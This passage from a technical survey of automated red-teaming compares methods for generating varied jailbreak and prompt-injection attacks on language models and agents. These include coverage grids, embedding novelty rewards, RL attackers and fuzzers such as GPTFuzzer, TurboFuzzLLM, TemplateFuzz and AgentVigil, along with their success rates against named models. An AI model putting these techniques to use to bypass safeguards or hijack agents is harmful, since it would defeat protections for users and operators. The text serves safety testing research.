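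Interviews with people who test models support the concern. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) found that choosing categories in advance keeps a test focused on its goals but can miss unexpected harms. *Organization Matters* (2025) found that developers who know the categories beforehand often strengthen the model against those specifically, which makes the categories less useful for testing. Refusals across the whole grid may then show only that the developers prepared the model for those categories.

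One response is to generate some of the variety during the search. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) invents new personas, both expert attackers and ordinary users, and rewrites prompts from their points of view. A tester can also add a cell for prompts that fit no category and read the prompts that collect there.

Fixed grids, though, give every search the same cells, which a tester needs in order to compare two searches or two versions of a model. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017), a work on engineering design, points out that groups which emerge during a search are uneven and differ from run to run.

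### Prompts in the wrong cell

Even a fairly accurate classifier can make coverage look much higher than it is. Suppose a search sends 2,000 prompts that belong to only 20 of 100 cells, and the classifier puts 5% of them in a random cell. Those 100 mistakes would fill about 51 of the other 80 cells, and coverage would rise from 20% to about 71%. Mistakes can also be hard to undo, because a strong attack placed in the wrong cell keeps out weaker prompts that belong there.

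Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell in advance, so it doesn't need the classifier, but it depends on the rewriting model to follow instructions. Samvelyan and colleagues partly checked this with a safety classifier that counts a success only if the response violates the cell's risk category. About 95% of the prompts for Llama 2 passed. They had no similar check on style.

When Ren-Jian Wang and colleagues used classifiers to assign Rainbow Teaming's prompts to cells, the prompts filled only 40% to 66% of the grid, depending on the model. Some of Rainbow Teaming's rewrites may not have matched their intended style. But this test used a larger grid and different starting prompts, so it doesn't prove that Rainbow Teaming's own labels were wrong.

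QDRT has the opposite problem, because its attackers learn to satisfy the same judge that later assigns their prompts to cells. Ren-Jian Wang and colleagues therefore relabelled the styles with another model that had not been used in training. QDRT's total scores fell by 2% to 10%, but it still came first on all three models. The risk categories and safety scores still came from the original judge.

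### How many cells to use

The same prompts can produce very different coverage figures depending on how the tester divides the grid. Suppose a search covers three types of harm and three styles, and finds six violations, each in a different cell and with at least one in every style. Exploit coverage is 6 of 9 cells, or 67%. If the tester merges the three types of harm, the same violations cover all three cells, or 100%. If the tester instead splits every style in two, they cover 6 of 18 cells, or 33%. Ren-Jian Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a different list of styles would change their scores, and they leave a systematic test to future work. Coverage figures from different grids, such as QDRT's 96% and Mitra's 16.7%, are therefore not comparable.

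Cell size also affects the search. With a single cell, MAP-Elites keeps only the highest-scoring prompt and loses its stepping stones. With thousands of cells, it keeps nearly every mutant. A budget of 500 queries allows about eight per cell on T-MAP's grid, five on Rainbow Teaming's, three on QDRT's and two on Mitra's. One sampled response is a noisy measurement, so two queries are hardly enough to compare a mutant with the cell's current prompt. Mouret and Clune suggest starting with large cells and dividing them during the search, which would suit a small budget.

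The wording of a category can matter too. Feffer and colleagues generated 22,500 attacks from 45 sets of instructions that differed in how specifically they named the harm, among other things. Instructions that named either a broad area, such as physical harm, or one specific harm led to more successful attacks than those that named a subcategory. Success rates were higher when the instructions included examples and lower when they explicitly defined the harm. In a search that passes category names to a rewriting model, a cell may therefore stay empty because of how the tester described it rather than because the target model is robust there.

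### Near-duplicates in a full archive

Different cells can also contain nearly the same attack. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) argue in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that this is to be expected, because the best solutions for different cells tend to have much in common and so occupy a small part of the space of possible solutions.

Rainbow Teaming filters out mutants that closely resemble their parents. Removing the filter raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but it also raised the overlap in wording between prompts from 0.42 to 0.79, on a scale where 1 means identical, because the search reused the same effective prompts in many cells. The filter compares a mutant only with its parent, so it can miss a close copy elsewhere in the archive.

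*T-MAP* concedes that archive coverage is not a definitive measure of diversity, because an attacker could fill most of the grid by presenting the same series of tool calls in different styles. It therefore also counts the distinct series of tool calls that carried out an attack. T-MAP found 21.8 per environment on average, compared with 12.8 for ordinary mutation across cells.

Its archives contained about 37 successful prompts per environment, so at least 15 must have led to the same series of tool calls as another prompt. Some of these may be different attacks, since an agent can use the same email tool for different purposes. Even so, the number of distinct series is harder to inflate than coverage because it depends on what the agent did. A chatbot without tools makes no calls, so a tester would have to compare its responses or activations instead.

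### The worst cell that remains

Even with accurate labels and no duplicates, high coverage says little about the most serious flaw that remains. Shihab and Afrin prove this for models that grade steps of mathematical reasoning, and the argument applies to any grid. Suppose developers have fixed 95% of the cells, so that the worst attack in each has a severity of at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average over all cells is then at most

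0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0975

but the worst attack in the remaining 5% could still have a severity of 1. In a simulation with 576 cells, Shihab and Afrin raised coverage from 55% to 82% without reducing the worst remaining severity, which stayed at 0.95. At 96% coverage, it was still 0.62.

The calculation also assumes that the developers know the worst attack in every fixed cell, but they know only the worst one their search has found. Two prompts in the same cell can differ greatly, so a fix for one may not stop the other. Shihab and Afrin show that a limit on the worst case requires a measure of distance between attacks. If every possible attack lies within a distance *r* of a tested one, every tested attack has a severity of at most *ε*, and severity changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, then no attack can have a severity above *ε* + *Lr*. For prompts in ordinary language, both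 *L* and *r* would be very hard to establish.

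## Distance between embeddings as coverage

An archive has no cell for a harm or style that nobody listed. Embeddings let a search measure how different two texts are without such a list, so it can favour prompts unlike any already tried.

### From a text to a novelty score

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. It splits the text into tokens, computes a vector for each, and usually averages them. Its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model for its main tests that produces 384 numbers per text.

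The usual measure of similarity between vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The novelty of a new test *x* is then

novelty(*x*) = 1 − (similarity between *x* and the nearest earlier test)

Take three harmless sentences, the first two of which are paraphrases, and suppose that an embedding model with only three dimensions gives these vectors, each of length 1:

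| Sentence | Vector | Similarity to nearest earlier sentence | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "How do I bake bread?" | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | – | 1 (by convention) |
| B: "What's the way to bake a loaf?" | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 (to A) | 0.04 |
| C: "When does the last train leave?" | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 (to B) | 0.52 |

The similarity of A and B is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. They share hardly any words, so comparing their wording would have marked B as new.

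### Curiosity-driven red teaming

Novelty scores entered attack search through reinforcement learning, which trains an attacker model to write prompts that earn a high reward. An attacker that is rewarded only for success soon repeats the few prompts that work. To prevent this, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, trained the attacker to maximise the average of

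*R*(*y*) − *β* KL − *λ*ₑ log *π*(*x*) + *λ*₁ *B*₁(*x*) + *λ*₂ *B*₂(*x*)

for a prompt *x* and the target's response *y*:

- *R*(*y*) is a classifier's estimate of how toxic the response is.
- KL measures how far the attacker has moved from the original language model. The penalty keeps its prompts close to natural language.
- *π*(*x*) is the probability that the attacker gave to its own prompt. Improbable prompts earn more, which keeps the attacker's output random.
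- *B*₁ is minus the overlap in short word sequences between *x* and all earlier prompts.
- *B*₂ is minus the cosine similarity between *x* and the earlier prompts. The published formula adds up the similarities, although later work describes this term as an average.

The weights were *β* = 0.001, *λ*ₑ = 0.01 and *λ*₁ = *λ*₂ = 1. For targets that follow instructions, Hong and colleagues added a penalty for gibberish.

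The attacker was GPT-2, with 137 million parameters, and each experiment was run three times. When the target was a version of GPT-2 that continues film reviews, the curious attacker got about as many toxic responses as ordinary reinforcement learning did, using more varied prompts. Its prompts were also more varied against two models that follow instructions, and there it got more toxic responses as well. The attacker had been trained to improve the same two quantities used to measure diversity, so the measures favoured it.

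The attacker also found 196 prompts for which the classifier labeled Llama 2's responses toxic. The examples raise doubts about the classifier. In one, Llama 2 politely told the user that a language model can't become a doctor, and the classifier gave a 94% probability of toxicity. A search for unusual prompts may also find responses on which the classifier is least reliable.

### DiveR-CT: a threshold for success and a shorter memory

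The next step was *DiveR-CT*. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, point out that an average over all earlier prompts becomes less useful as the history grows. Suppose a search has sent sentence A 100 times and now sends C repeatedly. The similarity of A and C is 0.36, so C's novelty is:

| | Average over all earlier prompts | Average over the 16 nearest | Nearest only |
|---|---|---|---|
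| First time | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Second time | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Seventeenth time | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |

With the full average, the attacker can keep earning nearly the same reward for one unusual prompt. DiveR-CT uses the 16 nearest.

It also changes the role of success. The attacker maximises novelty and randomness, minus the KL penalty, subject to two constraints: the average unsafe score must reach a threshold *t*, and the prompts must be fluent enough. The training handles the first constraint by adding

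*λ* × (unsafe score − *t*)

to the reward. It raises *λ* while the average score is below *t* and lowers it while the average is above. Once the average is high enough, there is little to gain from pushing a score of 0.83 up to 0.96, and the attacker can concentrate on novelty.

Andrew Zhao and colleagues compared this with the curiosity method on a small instruction-following version of GPT-2, at similar success rates and over three runs. The Vendi score rises with the effective number of different texts in a set.

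| Method | Attack success rate | Average distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 87% | 0.360 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, *t* = 0.9 | 87% | 0.378 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity, lower weight on success | 69% | 0.363 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, *t* = 0.7 | 69% | 0.391 | 0.123 |
| Curiosity, lowest weight on success | 44% | 0.355 | 0.083 |
| DiveR-CT, *t* = 0.5 | 49% | 0.402 | 0.128 |

Part of the gain comes from the shorter memory. Adding the 16-neighbour rule to the curiosity method gave a Vendi score of 0.102 at a success rate of 48%, a little under halfway from 0.083 to 0.128.

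The choice of diversity measure also matters. A version of DiveR-CT that averaged distance over the whole history had the largest average distance of the variants tested at *t* = 0.7 (0.411), which is the quantity it optimised, but it did worse than the 16-neighbour version on the three other diversity measures.

### Separating style from subject

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, use the nearest earlier attempt, as in the bread example. Their attacker receives a goal and makes several attempts at it in a row, each with the earlier ones in view. From the second attempt on, its reward includes

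1 − (highest similarity between this attempt and any earlier attempt at the goal)

They wanted new tactics rather than new subjects, so they first removed the subject from the embeddings. They embedded example attacks for all the goals in a training batch, found the subspace those embeddings span, and subtracted each prompt embedding's component in that subspace. The remainder should mostly reflect style.

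The attacker could also raise its novelty by adding arbitrary text, so Beutel and colleagues penalised length. They multiplied the rewards for success, novelty and length rather than adding them, so that the attacker couldn't make up for a low reward with a high one elsewhere. For the first attempt, they replaced the novelty term with a reward for staying close to an example attack.

The target was GPT-4 Turbo, and the results below are averages over ten attempts per goal and, for the trained attackers, three training runs:

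| Method | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reward for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Several attempts, overall novelty | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Several attempts, style novelty | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

Each version of the new method did best on the kind of diversity it was trained for. The curiosity figure is unreliable because its standard deviation between runs was 42 percentage points.

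"Success" here means that a moderation model flagged the response, whatever its subject. When Beutel and colleagues instead checked whether the response met the assigned goal, the success rate of both versions fell to 3%. The attacks had mostly strayed from their goals and elicited whatever the moderation model would flag. A fuzzer with a novelty score could drift from its request in the same way.

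### How trained attackers lose their variety

Two studies from November 2026 measured how the variety of attacks disappears when success is the only reward. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) set out to reproduce a loss of diversity from an earlier experiment, *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which trained an attacker and a defender against each other. Tava used an attacker with 14 billion parameters and a smaller defender. Each of the three runs had 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates.

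After every attacker update, the attacker wrote eight prompts for each of 26 harmful requests. Tava then calculated

diversity retention = (average distance between prompts for the same request, summed over requests) / (the same sum for the untrained attacker)

A value of 0.75 means that a quarter of the original spread has gone.

The follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), looked for the cause. It ran each of three set-ups once: both models training as before, a fixed defender, and an attacker with half the learning rate. It also reanalysed the 72 attacker updates from the first study.

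| Run | Update at which retention first fell below 0.75 | Retention after 24 updates | First-attempt success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, run 1 | 12 | 0.64 | 4% → 73% |
| First study, run 2 | 10 | 0.60 | 0% → 58% |
| First study, run 3 | 11 | 0.62 | 0% → 81% |
| Second study, both training | 16 | 0.55 | 4% → 96% |
| Second study, fixed defender | 10 | 0.52 | 4% → 77% |
| Second study, half learning rate | 19 | 0.71 | 4% → 50% |

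In two of the first three runs, retention rose to 1.41 and 1.66 before it fell. By a stricter test, which required three successive checkpoints with the whole confidence interval below 0.75, the narrowing began only at updates 22, 22 and 20. A tester who checks diversity only early in a session could therefore miss the narrowing.

The second study considered six explanations for the decline in variety. The attacker's prompts became less varied even against a fixed defender, so the decline doesn't require the defender to adapt. They also became less varied at half the learning rate, where every update was small. The random selection of prompts for each update made almost no difference to their variety. The attackers' prompts grew longer, and longer prompts tend to lie closer together, but this accounts for only part of the decline.

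The remaining explanations are the reward itself and an advantage that some attacks have from the start. In all 72 earlier updates, successful prompts lay closer together than the full set of prompts. A prompt was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if its nearest neighbour in the previous round had succeeded. Training on success would therefore concentrate on such neighbourhoods. Tava did not test this by changing the reward, and the differences in timing are weak evidence because each set-up was run only once. Two runs with the same set-up up to that point already differed by 0.16 in retention after two updates.

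In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), by contrast, the more successful trained attackers also tended to produce more varied attacks. Adding a diversity reward improved both success and variety in some runs, but it made training less stable, and other runs collapsed.

A fuzzer doesn't retrain its mutating model, but a selection rule based on success has a similar effect, as the lopsided family trees of GPTFuzzer's bandit showed. If prompts near an earlier success are more likely to succeed, as the neighbour result suggests, a search that always moves away from its earlier tests loses that advantage. A search therefore needs to try new regions and also test near its earlier successes.

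### Why a novelty score is not yet coverage

A novelty score is above zero for any prompt that isn't an exact repeat, so it doesn't saturate as edge coverage does. The search therefore needs a threshold to decide which prompts to reject.

Even with a threshold, the score may not saturate within a realistic budget. A space of 384 dimensions has room for 384 vectors with no similarity to each other, and for vastly more if the threshold allows similarities up to 0.5. Real texts occupy only a small part of the space, but a 500-query search is unlikely to fill even that part.

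**The score depends on the embedding model.** *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. The average distance between essays was 0.825 for people and 0.824 for the models when measured with an embedding model for meaning. With an embedding model for style, it was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for the models. Both results are valid, but a search guided by the first embedding model would not detect the difference in style.

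Embedding models meant for the same purpose can also disagree. In *AutoPI* (2026), a study of attacks on agents, the same successful attacks had an average distance of 0.55 under one embedding model and 0.64 under another. With a threshold of 0.6, they would count as different only under the second model.

How a search combines distances also matters. Su and colleagues tested 21 diversity measures on sets of 10,000 texts whose variety they controlled. They advise against the most common measure, the average distance between all pairs. They recommend measures such as the average distance to the nearest neighbour for detecting how many categories a set contains. This supports comparing a mutant with its nearest earlier test, although they tested Wikipedia sentences rather than attacks.

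**A prompt can count as new when only its wording or topic has changed.** *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses RL-Hammer, an attacker rewarded for embedding distance. It learned to earn this reward by changing words and capital letters or by putting irrelevant text in front of the same attack. Ren-Jian Wang and colleagues likewise warn that distance between embeddings need not produce variety in attack style or type of harm. A change of topic would also raise the score, as it does with neuron coverage.

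*AutoPI* replaces names, addresses, account numbers and the attacker's goal with placeholders before embedding the text, to reduce the influence of topic. Two attacks that use the same method for different goals then have similar embeddings. This would help a fuzzer that inserts requests into templates, but the fuzzer would need a separate check that the request is still there.

### Clusters make distance discrete

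A tester can turn distance into coverage by dividing the embedding space into clusters. The usual algorithm, *k*-means, takes the embeddings of a set of trial prompts and places *K* centres so that each prompt is close to one of them. During the search, each mutant belongs to the cluster with the nearest centre and joins the pool if that cluster is still empty. RACC's cluster coverage does the same with a model's hidden states.

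The number of clusters then determines what counts as new. In the bread example, with one cluster, neither B nor C is new after A. With two sensibly placed clusters, only C is new. With three, each sentence can have its own cluster, so B counts as new even though it paraphrases A.

It also decides how quickly coverage fills up. Suppose each of 500 prompts is equally likely to land in any cluster. The expected numbers of new clusters are:

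| Clusters | First 100 prompts | Last 100 prompts | All 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43 | 0 | 50 |
| 500 | 91 | 41 | 316 |
| 5,000 | 99 | 91 | 476 |

With 50 clusters, the pool stays small, but coverage stops guiding the search after the first few hundred prompts. With 5,000 clusters, the pool keeps nearly every prompt. Real prompts are less evenly spread, so coverage would rise more slowly in all three cases.

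Tava's data show how much a coverage measure's level of detail can change the result. In one run of the first study, successful attacks became more evenly spread over seven broad families, such as role play and hypothetical framing, so a count of families would have shown no narrowing. Yet the average distance between attacks of the same family on the same request fell from 0.208 to 0.130. In the second study, a much finer measure based on three-word sequences also failed to detect narrowing. It started near its maximum and stayed there, even as more than 80% of the training prompts in two of the set-ups came to share the same first four words.

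Two nearly identical prompts can fall into different clusters, so a tester can require each new prompt to be a minimum distance from all earlier prompts as well as in a new cluster. Like RACC's clusters, those based on trial prompts have no place for an unforeseen kind of attack. Recomputing the clusters during the search would help, but it changes what each cluster represents, so the tester would have to reassign all earlier prompts before comparing coverage over time.

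### What to embed

The search can embed prompts before it sends anything to the target model, so it can send only the most novel mutants. A given prompt also gets the same embedding every time. But, like a cell defined by harm and style, the embedding describes only the prompt.

The response does reflect what the target did. A general discussion of the topic should lie far from a flat refusal, so response embeddings might pick out some of the partial progress that a yes-or-no judge misses. But responses vary from sample to sample, even when the prompt is the same. Hong and colleagues compared their method with an attacker rewarded for the variety of the target's responses, and that attacker's prompts were much less varied. In eight of nine published examples, it asked almost exactly the same question, and the target answered differently each time.

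A fuzzer can guard against this by measuring the noise first. If resending a seed five times produces responses up to 0.15 apart, a mutant should count as new only if its response is further away than that. Checking 20 seeds this way would take 100 queries, a fifth of a 500-query budget, so the tester might check only a few seeds and use one threshold for all 20.

He and colleagues embed neither. They study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. For each successful attack, a language model explains how the text diverts the agent, leaving out the details of the task. PIPETTE embeds these explanations and learns a small dictionary of basic strategies, so that each explanation is roughly a weighted sum of a few of them. A grading model then rates how fully the known strategies explain a new attack, on a scale rescaled to run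 from 0 to 1. The attacker's extra reward is

success × (1 − how fully known strategies explain the attack)

PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary at intervals but keeps the old explanations, so the attacker can't earn the reward again by returning to an earlier strategy.

To test coverage, He and colleagues measured how well each attacker's dictionary explained a separate set of attacks. The score for RL-Hammer's dictionary levelled off at about 0.20 on one target and 0.35 on another, while PIPETTE's reached 0.60 and 0.77. PIPETTE may have had an advantage because the same kind of rating guided its training.

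Attackers that succeeded more often did not reliably produce more useful variety. On one model, an attacker called PISmith succeeded on 69% of the training tasks, and another called RL-Hammer succeeded on 33%. The strongest of three new attacks then succeeded 47.5% of the time after the model had trained on PISmith's attacks, but 27.5% after it had trained on RL-Hammer's.

PIPETTE's main limitation for a fuzzer is that it explains only successful attacks and multiplies its novelty score by success, so every refused prompt scores zero. A fuzzer could ask for explanations of refused prompts too, but a language model can describe a prompt's strategy even when that strategy had no effect on the target. The search would still need evidence from the target's response or activations that the strategy changed something.

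## Published language model fuzzers compared part by part

Four later attack searches share GPTFuzzer's loop but schedule it differently. *TURBOFUZZLLM* (Goel, Wu and colleagues, 2025) aims to succeed on more harmful questions with fewer queries. *JBFuzz* (Gohil, 2025) replaces the mutating model and the judge model with much faster tools. *AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) attacks agents through prompt injection. *TemplateFuzz* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the question unchanged and mutates the chat template, the standing instructions and markers that software puts around a user's message before the model reads it.

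| Fuzzer | Seed selection | Energy | Admission rule | Feedback signal | Access needed | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer (2023) | Tree search (MCTS-Explore) | 1 mutant, tried on every question | At least one violation | Share of questions solved | Prompts and responses | 50,000 queries for 100 questions |
| TurboFuzzLLM (2025) | Bandit that favours recent results | 1 mutant, dropped early if it keeps failing | Solves at least one unsolved question | Share of unsolved questions it solves | Prompts and responses | 4,000 queries for 200 questions |
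| JBFuzz (2025) | Random, weighted by past success | 1 mutant, tried on 1 question | None (the pool never grows) | Violation or not | Prompts and responses | 1,000 queries for 100 questions |
| AgentVigil (2025) | Bandit over all seeds | 3 or 10 mutants per round | None (every mutant joins) | Share of tasks hijacked, plus a bonus for new ones | Text that the agent will read, and whether the attack worked | 10 rounds |
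| TemplateFuzz (2026) | Tree search with pruning | 1 template, tried on every question | Above-average success and little loss of accuracy | Share of questions solved, and accuracy on ordinary questions | Control of the chat template | 100 rounds of 520 questions |

TemplateFuzz needs the most access, so it mainly suits open models. Shen and colleagues also tried it on five commercial models by writing imitation templates into the prompt, and reached success rates of 80% to 100%.

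None of the five fuzzers has a power schedule like AFLFast's, but the number of queries they use to test one mutant ranges from one in JBFuzz to more than 500 in TemplateFuzz.

### How long to test each mutant

GPTFuzzer tries each new template on every question, even if the first fifty all end in refusal. TurboFuzzLLM takes the questions in random order and drops the template after a set number of consecutive failures, equal to 10% of the number of questions but at least 4 and at most 20. With 200 questions, it rejects a template that never works after 20 queries instead of 200, so 4,000 queries are enough to reject 200 such templates instead of 20.

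The search sometimes drops a template that would have worked. A template that works on 5% of questions has a 36% chance of failing on all of the first 20, and one that works on 10% has a 12% chance. A template that has succeeded at least once stays in the pool, and a "no change" mutation lets the search test it later on the questions it skipped.

Goel and colleagues removed parts of TurboFuzzLLM in turn and ran each version on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with 200 questions and 4,000 queries:

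| Version | Questions solved | Successful templates |
|---|---|---|
| Full TurboFuzzLLM | 98% | 38 |
| No early stopping | 31% | 5 |
| No warm-up | 93% | 43 |
| No early stopping or warm-up | 42% | 7 |
| No new mutations | 54% | 17 |
| GPTFuzzer's tree search instead of the bandit | 72% | 14 |
| Random choice of mutation | 75% | 22 |
| Neither new selection rule | 76% | 20 |
| GPTFuzzer | 28% | 8 |

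The figure of 31% probably exaggerates the value of early stopping. In the warm-up, TurboFuzzLLM tries the original templates before it mutates any, and without early stopping it tests each one on every unsolved question. If the collection was about as large as GPTFuzzer's 77 templates, the warm-up alone could use up the budget. Leaving the warm-up out of both versions gives a fairer comparison, in which early stopping raises the result from 42% to 93%. That gain is still larger than the gain from the new mutations or the new selection rules.

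A later test by Shen and colleagues fits this explanation. They gave GPTFuzzer and TurboFuzzLLM 100 templates each and tried every template on 520 questions, so stopping early could not save anything. Over twelve open models, GPTFuzzer's best template worked on 69.2% of the questions on average, and TurboFuzzLLM's on 68.4%. The five best templates together reached 89.1% for GPTFuzzer and 83.9% for TurboFuzzLLM. The measure also suits TurboFuzzLLM less well, because TurboFuzzLLM looks for templates that work on the remaining questions, not one template that works on them all.

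TurboFuzzLLM again did better than GPTFuzzer when each search had a single question, but TemplateFuzz did better than both. On Llama 2 7B, with at most 100 queries per question, GPTFuzzer solved 15 of 50 questions, TurboFuzzLLM 33 and TemplateFuzz 47. Shen and colleagues report the average number of queries for the solved questions only. Including the queries spent on unsolved questions, GPTFuzzer used about 272 queries per solved question, TurboFuzzLLM about 98 and TemplateFuzz about 19.

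### What better selection was worth

TurboFuzzLLM gives each template a value and updates it after every turn:

new value = 0.7 × old value + 0.3 × reward

The reward is the share of questions that the mutant solved, plus a very small term based on the best value in the pool. At first the search picks templates at random. The probability of a random pick shrinks by 3% a turn until it reaches 20%, which takes about 53 turns. On the other turns, the search draws a template with a probability proportional to its value.

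Recent results count most, so a template that earned 0.5 on each of ten turns and then failed five times has a value of about 0.08, whereas its plain average would be 0.33. This weighting suits TurboFuzzLLM, which removes each question once a template has solved it, because a template that did well on the easy questions may be useless for the hard ones that remain.

Replacing this bandit with GPTFuzzer's tree search reduced the share of questions solved from 98% to 72%. Also removing the new rule for choosing mutations raised it to 76%. Either the bandit and the mutation rule help only in combination, or results vary by several points from run to run. Goel and colleagues give one figure per version, so we can't tell which from the table.

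JBFuzz is a simpler test of seed selection, because its pool never changes. It swaps about a quarter of a template's words for synonyms, inserts one randomly drawn question and sends the result. If the response is a violation, JBFuzz updates the weight of the original template and saves the mutant, but never mutates that mutant again. The search therefore only has to learn which of the initial templates work. Gohil compared five selection rules on GPT-3.5, using a version from early 2024:

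| Selection rule | Questions solved | Queries used | Share of queries that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 of 100 | 624 | 67% |
| Weighted random | 100 of 100 | 435 | 84% |
| ε-greedy (usually picks the best seed so far) | 88 of 100 | 1,000 (the limit) | 32% |
| Upper confidence bound | 100 of 100 | 552 | 82% |
| EXP3 | 100 of 100 | 531 | 90% |

Gohil concludes that the choice among the four rules that solved every question hardly matters, and chose weighted random for its simplicity. But the number of queries here depends mostly on luck. There were far more successes than questions, so JBFuzz evidently kept drawing questions it had already solved. Even if every query succeeded, it would need 519 random draws on average to reach all 100 questions, with a standard deviation of about 126. The success rates in the last column are more informative. The target was so weak that random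 choice succeeded 67% of the time, and the three good rules that use feedback raised that to between 82% and 90%.

The poor result for ε-greedy may come from the update rule. JBFuzz changes a template's weight only after a success, so a template that succeeds early could keep its lead even if it mostly fails afterwards.

TemplateFuzz has the clearest comparison with random choice on a more resistant model. On Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, its best template after 100 rounds worked on 96% of the questions, compared with 74% for random choice and 83% for a genetic algorithm. The random version chose both the seed and the mutation at random, so the 22-point difference combines the effects of both choices.

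Part of TemplateFuzz's scheduling protects the quality of the model's answers, because a damaged chat template can make a model produce nonsense. It rates each kind of mutation by

0.2 × success rate + 0.8 × accuracy on ordinary questions

and adds a bonus for kinds it has seldom used. A mutation with 90% success and 60% accuracy scores 0.66 before the bonus, the same as one with 50% success and 70% accuracy. The full version left accuracy almost unchanged, while random choice lowered it by 3.4%.

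In all three systems, feedback gave a clear advantage over random choice or an older rule, but the targets date from 2023 and 2024. The closest thing to a harder target is a version of Gemma 7B that Goel and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,171 successful attack prompts, each paired with a safe response. After this fine-tuning, TurboFuzzLLM solved 26% of the questions instead of 100%, and used 76 queries per solved question instead of 7. They ran their ablations only on GPT-4o, so we don't know whether the bandit still helped when successes were this rare.

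### AgentVigil's tree search is a bandit

Zhun Wang and colleagues describe AgentVigil's selection rule as Monte Carlo tree search, but their pseudocode never moves down a tree. It computes one number for every seed in the pool:

score + *C* √(ln(*N* + 1) / *n*)

Here *n* is the seed's visit count, *N* is the sum of all visit counts, and *C* sets the weight of the bonus. A tiny constant prevents division by zero. The search picks the seed with the highest result, or the top two if the mutation combines two seeds. This selection rule is an upper confidence bound bandit over all nodes.

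The family tree affects only the visit counts. When a mutant joins the pool, the counts of its parent and all earlier ancestors go up by one, which shrinks the bonus for all of them. A seed's score is its own test result, and its mutants' results never change it. In GPTFuzzer, by contrast, a seed's average depends on how well its mutants do, so a template that works well but produces weak mutants is selected less often.

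The bonus may also outweigh the score. If new seeds start with a count of zero, their bonus is so large that the search always picks the best seed it has not yet tried. Most mutations use up one untried seed and add another, so a run of 30 or 100 mutants might hardly ever return to an earlier seed.

Much of AgentVigil's success comes from its initial templates. AgentDojo is a benchmark of agents that handle email, calendars and bank accounts. Its own handwritten attacks hijacked an agent based on o3-mini in 38% of tasks. AgentVigil's initial templates reached 63% before any fuzzing, and ten rounds of fuzzing raised this to 71%. For a web agent based on GPT-4o, the corresponding figures were 36%, 54% and 70%. Better initial templates account for 25 of the 33 points gained on the first benchmark and 18 of the 34 on the second.

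Progress was slower when Zhun Wang and colleagues replaced both the scoring and the selection rule with random choice. They plot this result but don't give numbers, and the value of the bandit alone is unclear because they didn't test the two changes separately. The prompts were also specific to their target. On AgentDojo, the five best prompts found against o3-mini hijacked 3% of the same tasks when the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the handwritten attacks hijacked 12%.

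### Which mutants join the pool

All five systems use the fuzzer's loop, and most also use a bandit or a tree built on one. None uses AFL's admission rule, which keeps an input if it reaches new coverage. GPTFuzzer, TurboFuzzLLM and TemplateFuzz admit mutants that succeed as attacks, and TemplateFuzz requires above-average success. JBFuzz doesn't add mutants to its pool. AgentVigil adds every mutant, including refused prompts, whether or not it made the agent do something new. This is practical only because AgentVigil makes so few mutants.

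Two of the systems do keep a kind of coverage record, with harmful questions or tasks in place of edges. TurboFuzzLLM removes solved questions, so a mutant has to solve one that no earlier template has solved. AgentVigil adds a bonus to a seed's score:

score = (tasks hijacked + *C* × tasks hijacked for the first time) / (tasks tried)

where this *C* is a separate constant that sets the size of the bonus. Suppose it is 1 and each seed has 20 tasks. A seed that hijacks 10 tasks, all of them hijacked before, scores 0.50. A seed that hijacks only 6, including 5 new ones, scores 0.55 and ranks higher.

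These records make a search less likely to solve the same easy questions repeatedly. But the search adds to them only after a success, so both stay empty if the model refuses everything.

### Distance through an agent's code

Much of an agent is ordinary software that loads files, passes arguments to tools and runs commands. A fuzzer can trace this software the way AFL traces any other program. It also has the map of the program that AFLGo needs, which a language model lacks.

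*Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) introduced TrustProbe, which uses such a map to test agent skills. A skill is an installable package of instructions and code for a particular task, and a malicious author could use one to misdirect the agent. TrustProbe first analyses the agent's source code for chains of function calls that lead from a skill's content to a sensitive operation, such as running a command. It found 1,566 such chains across 11 open-source agents.

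A language model then writes one test skill per path, with a unique marker in it. TrustProbe installs the skill, runs the agent in a fresh session and records the sensitive calls. It reports a vulnerability only if the marker arrives in the arguments of the target operation along the expected path, and a separate check confirms a harmful effect. Other seeds compete for further mutation by their scores:

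score = *σ* + 10/(1 + *d*) − (turns for this seed) − (turns for this path)

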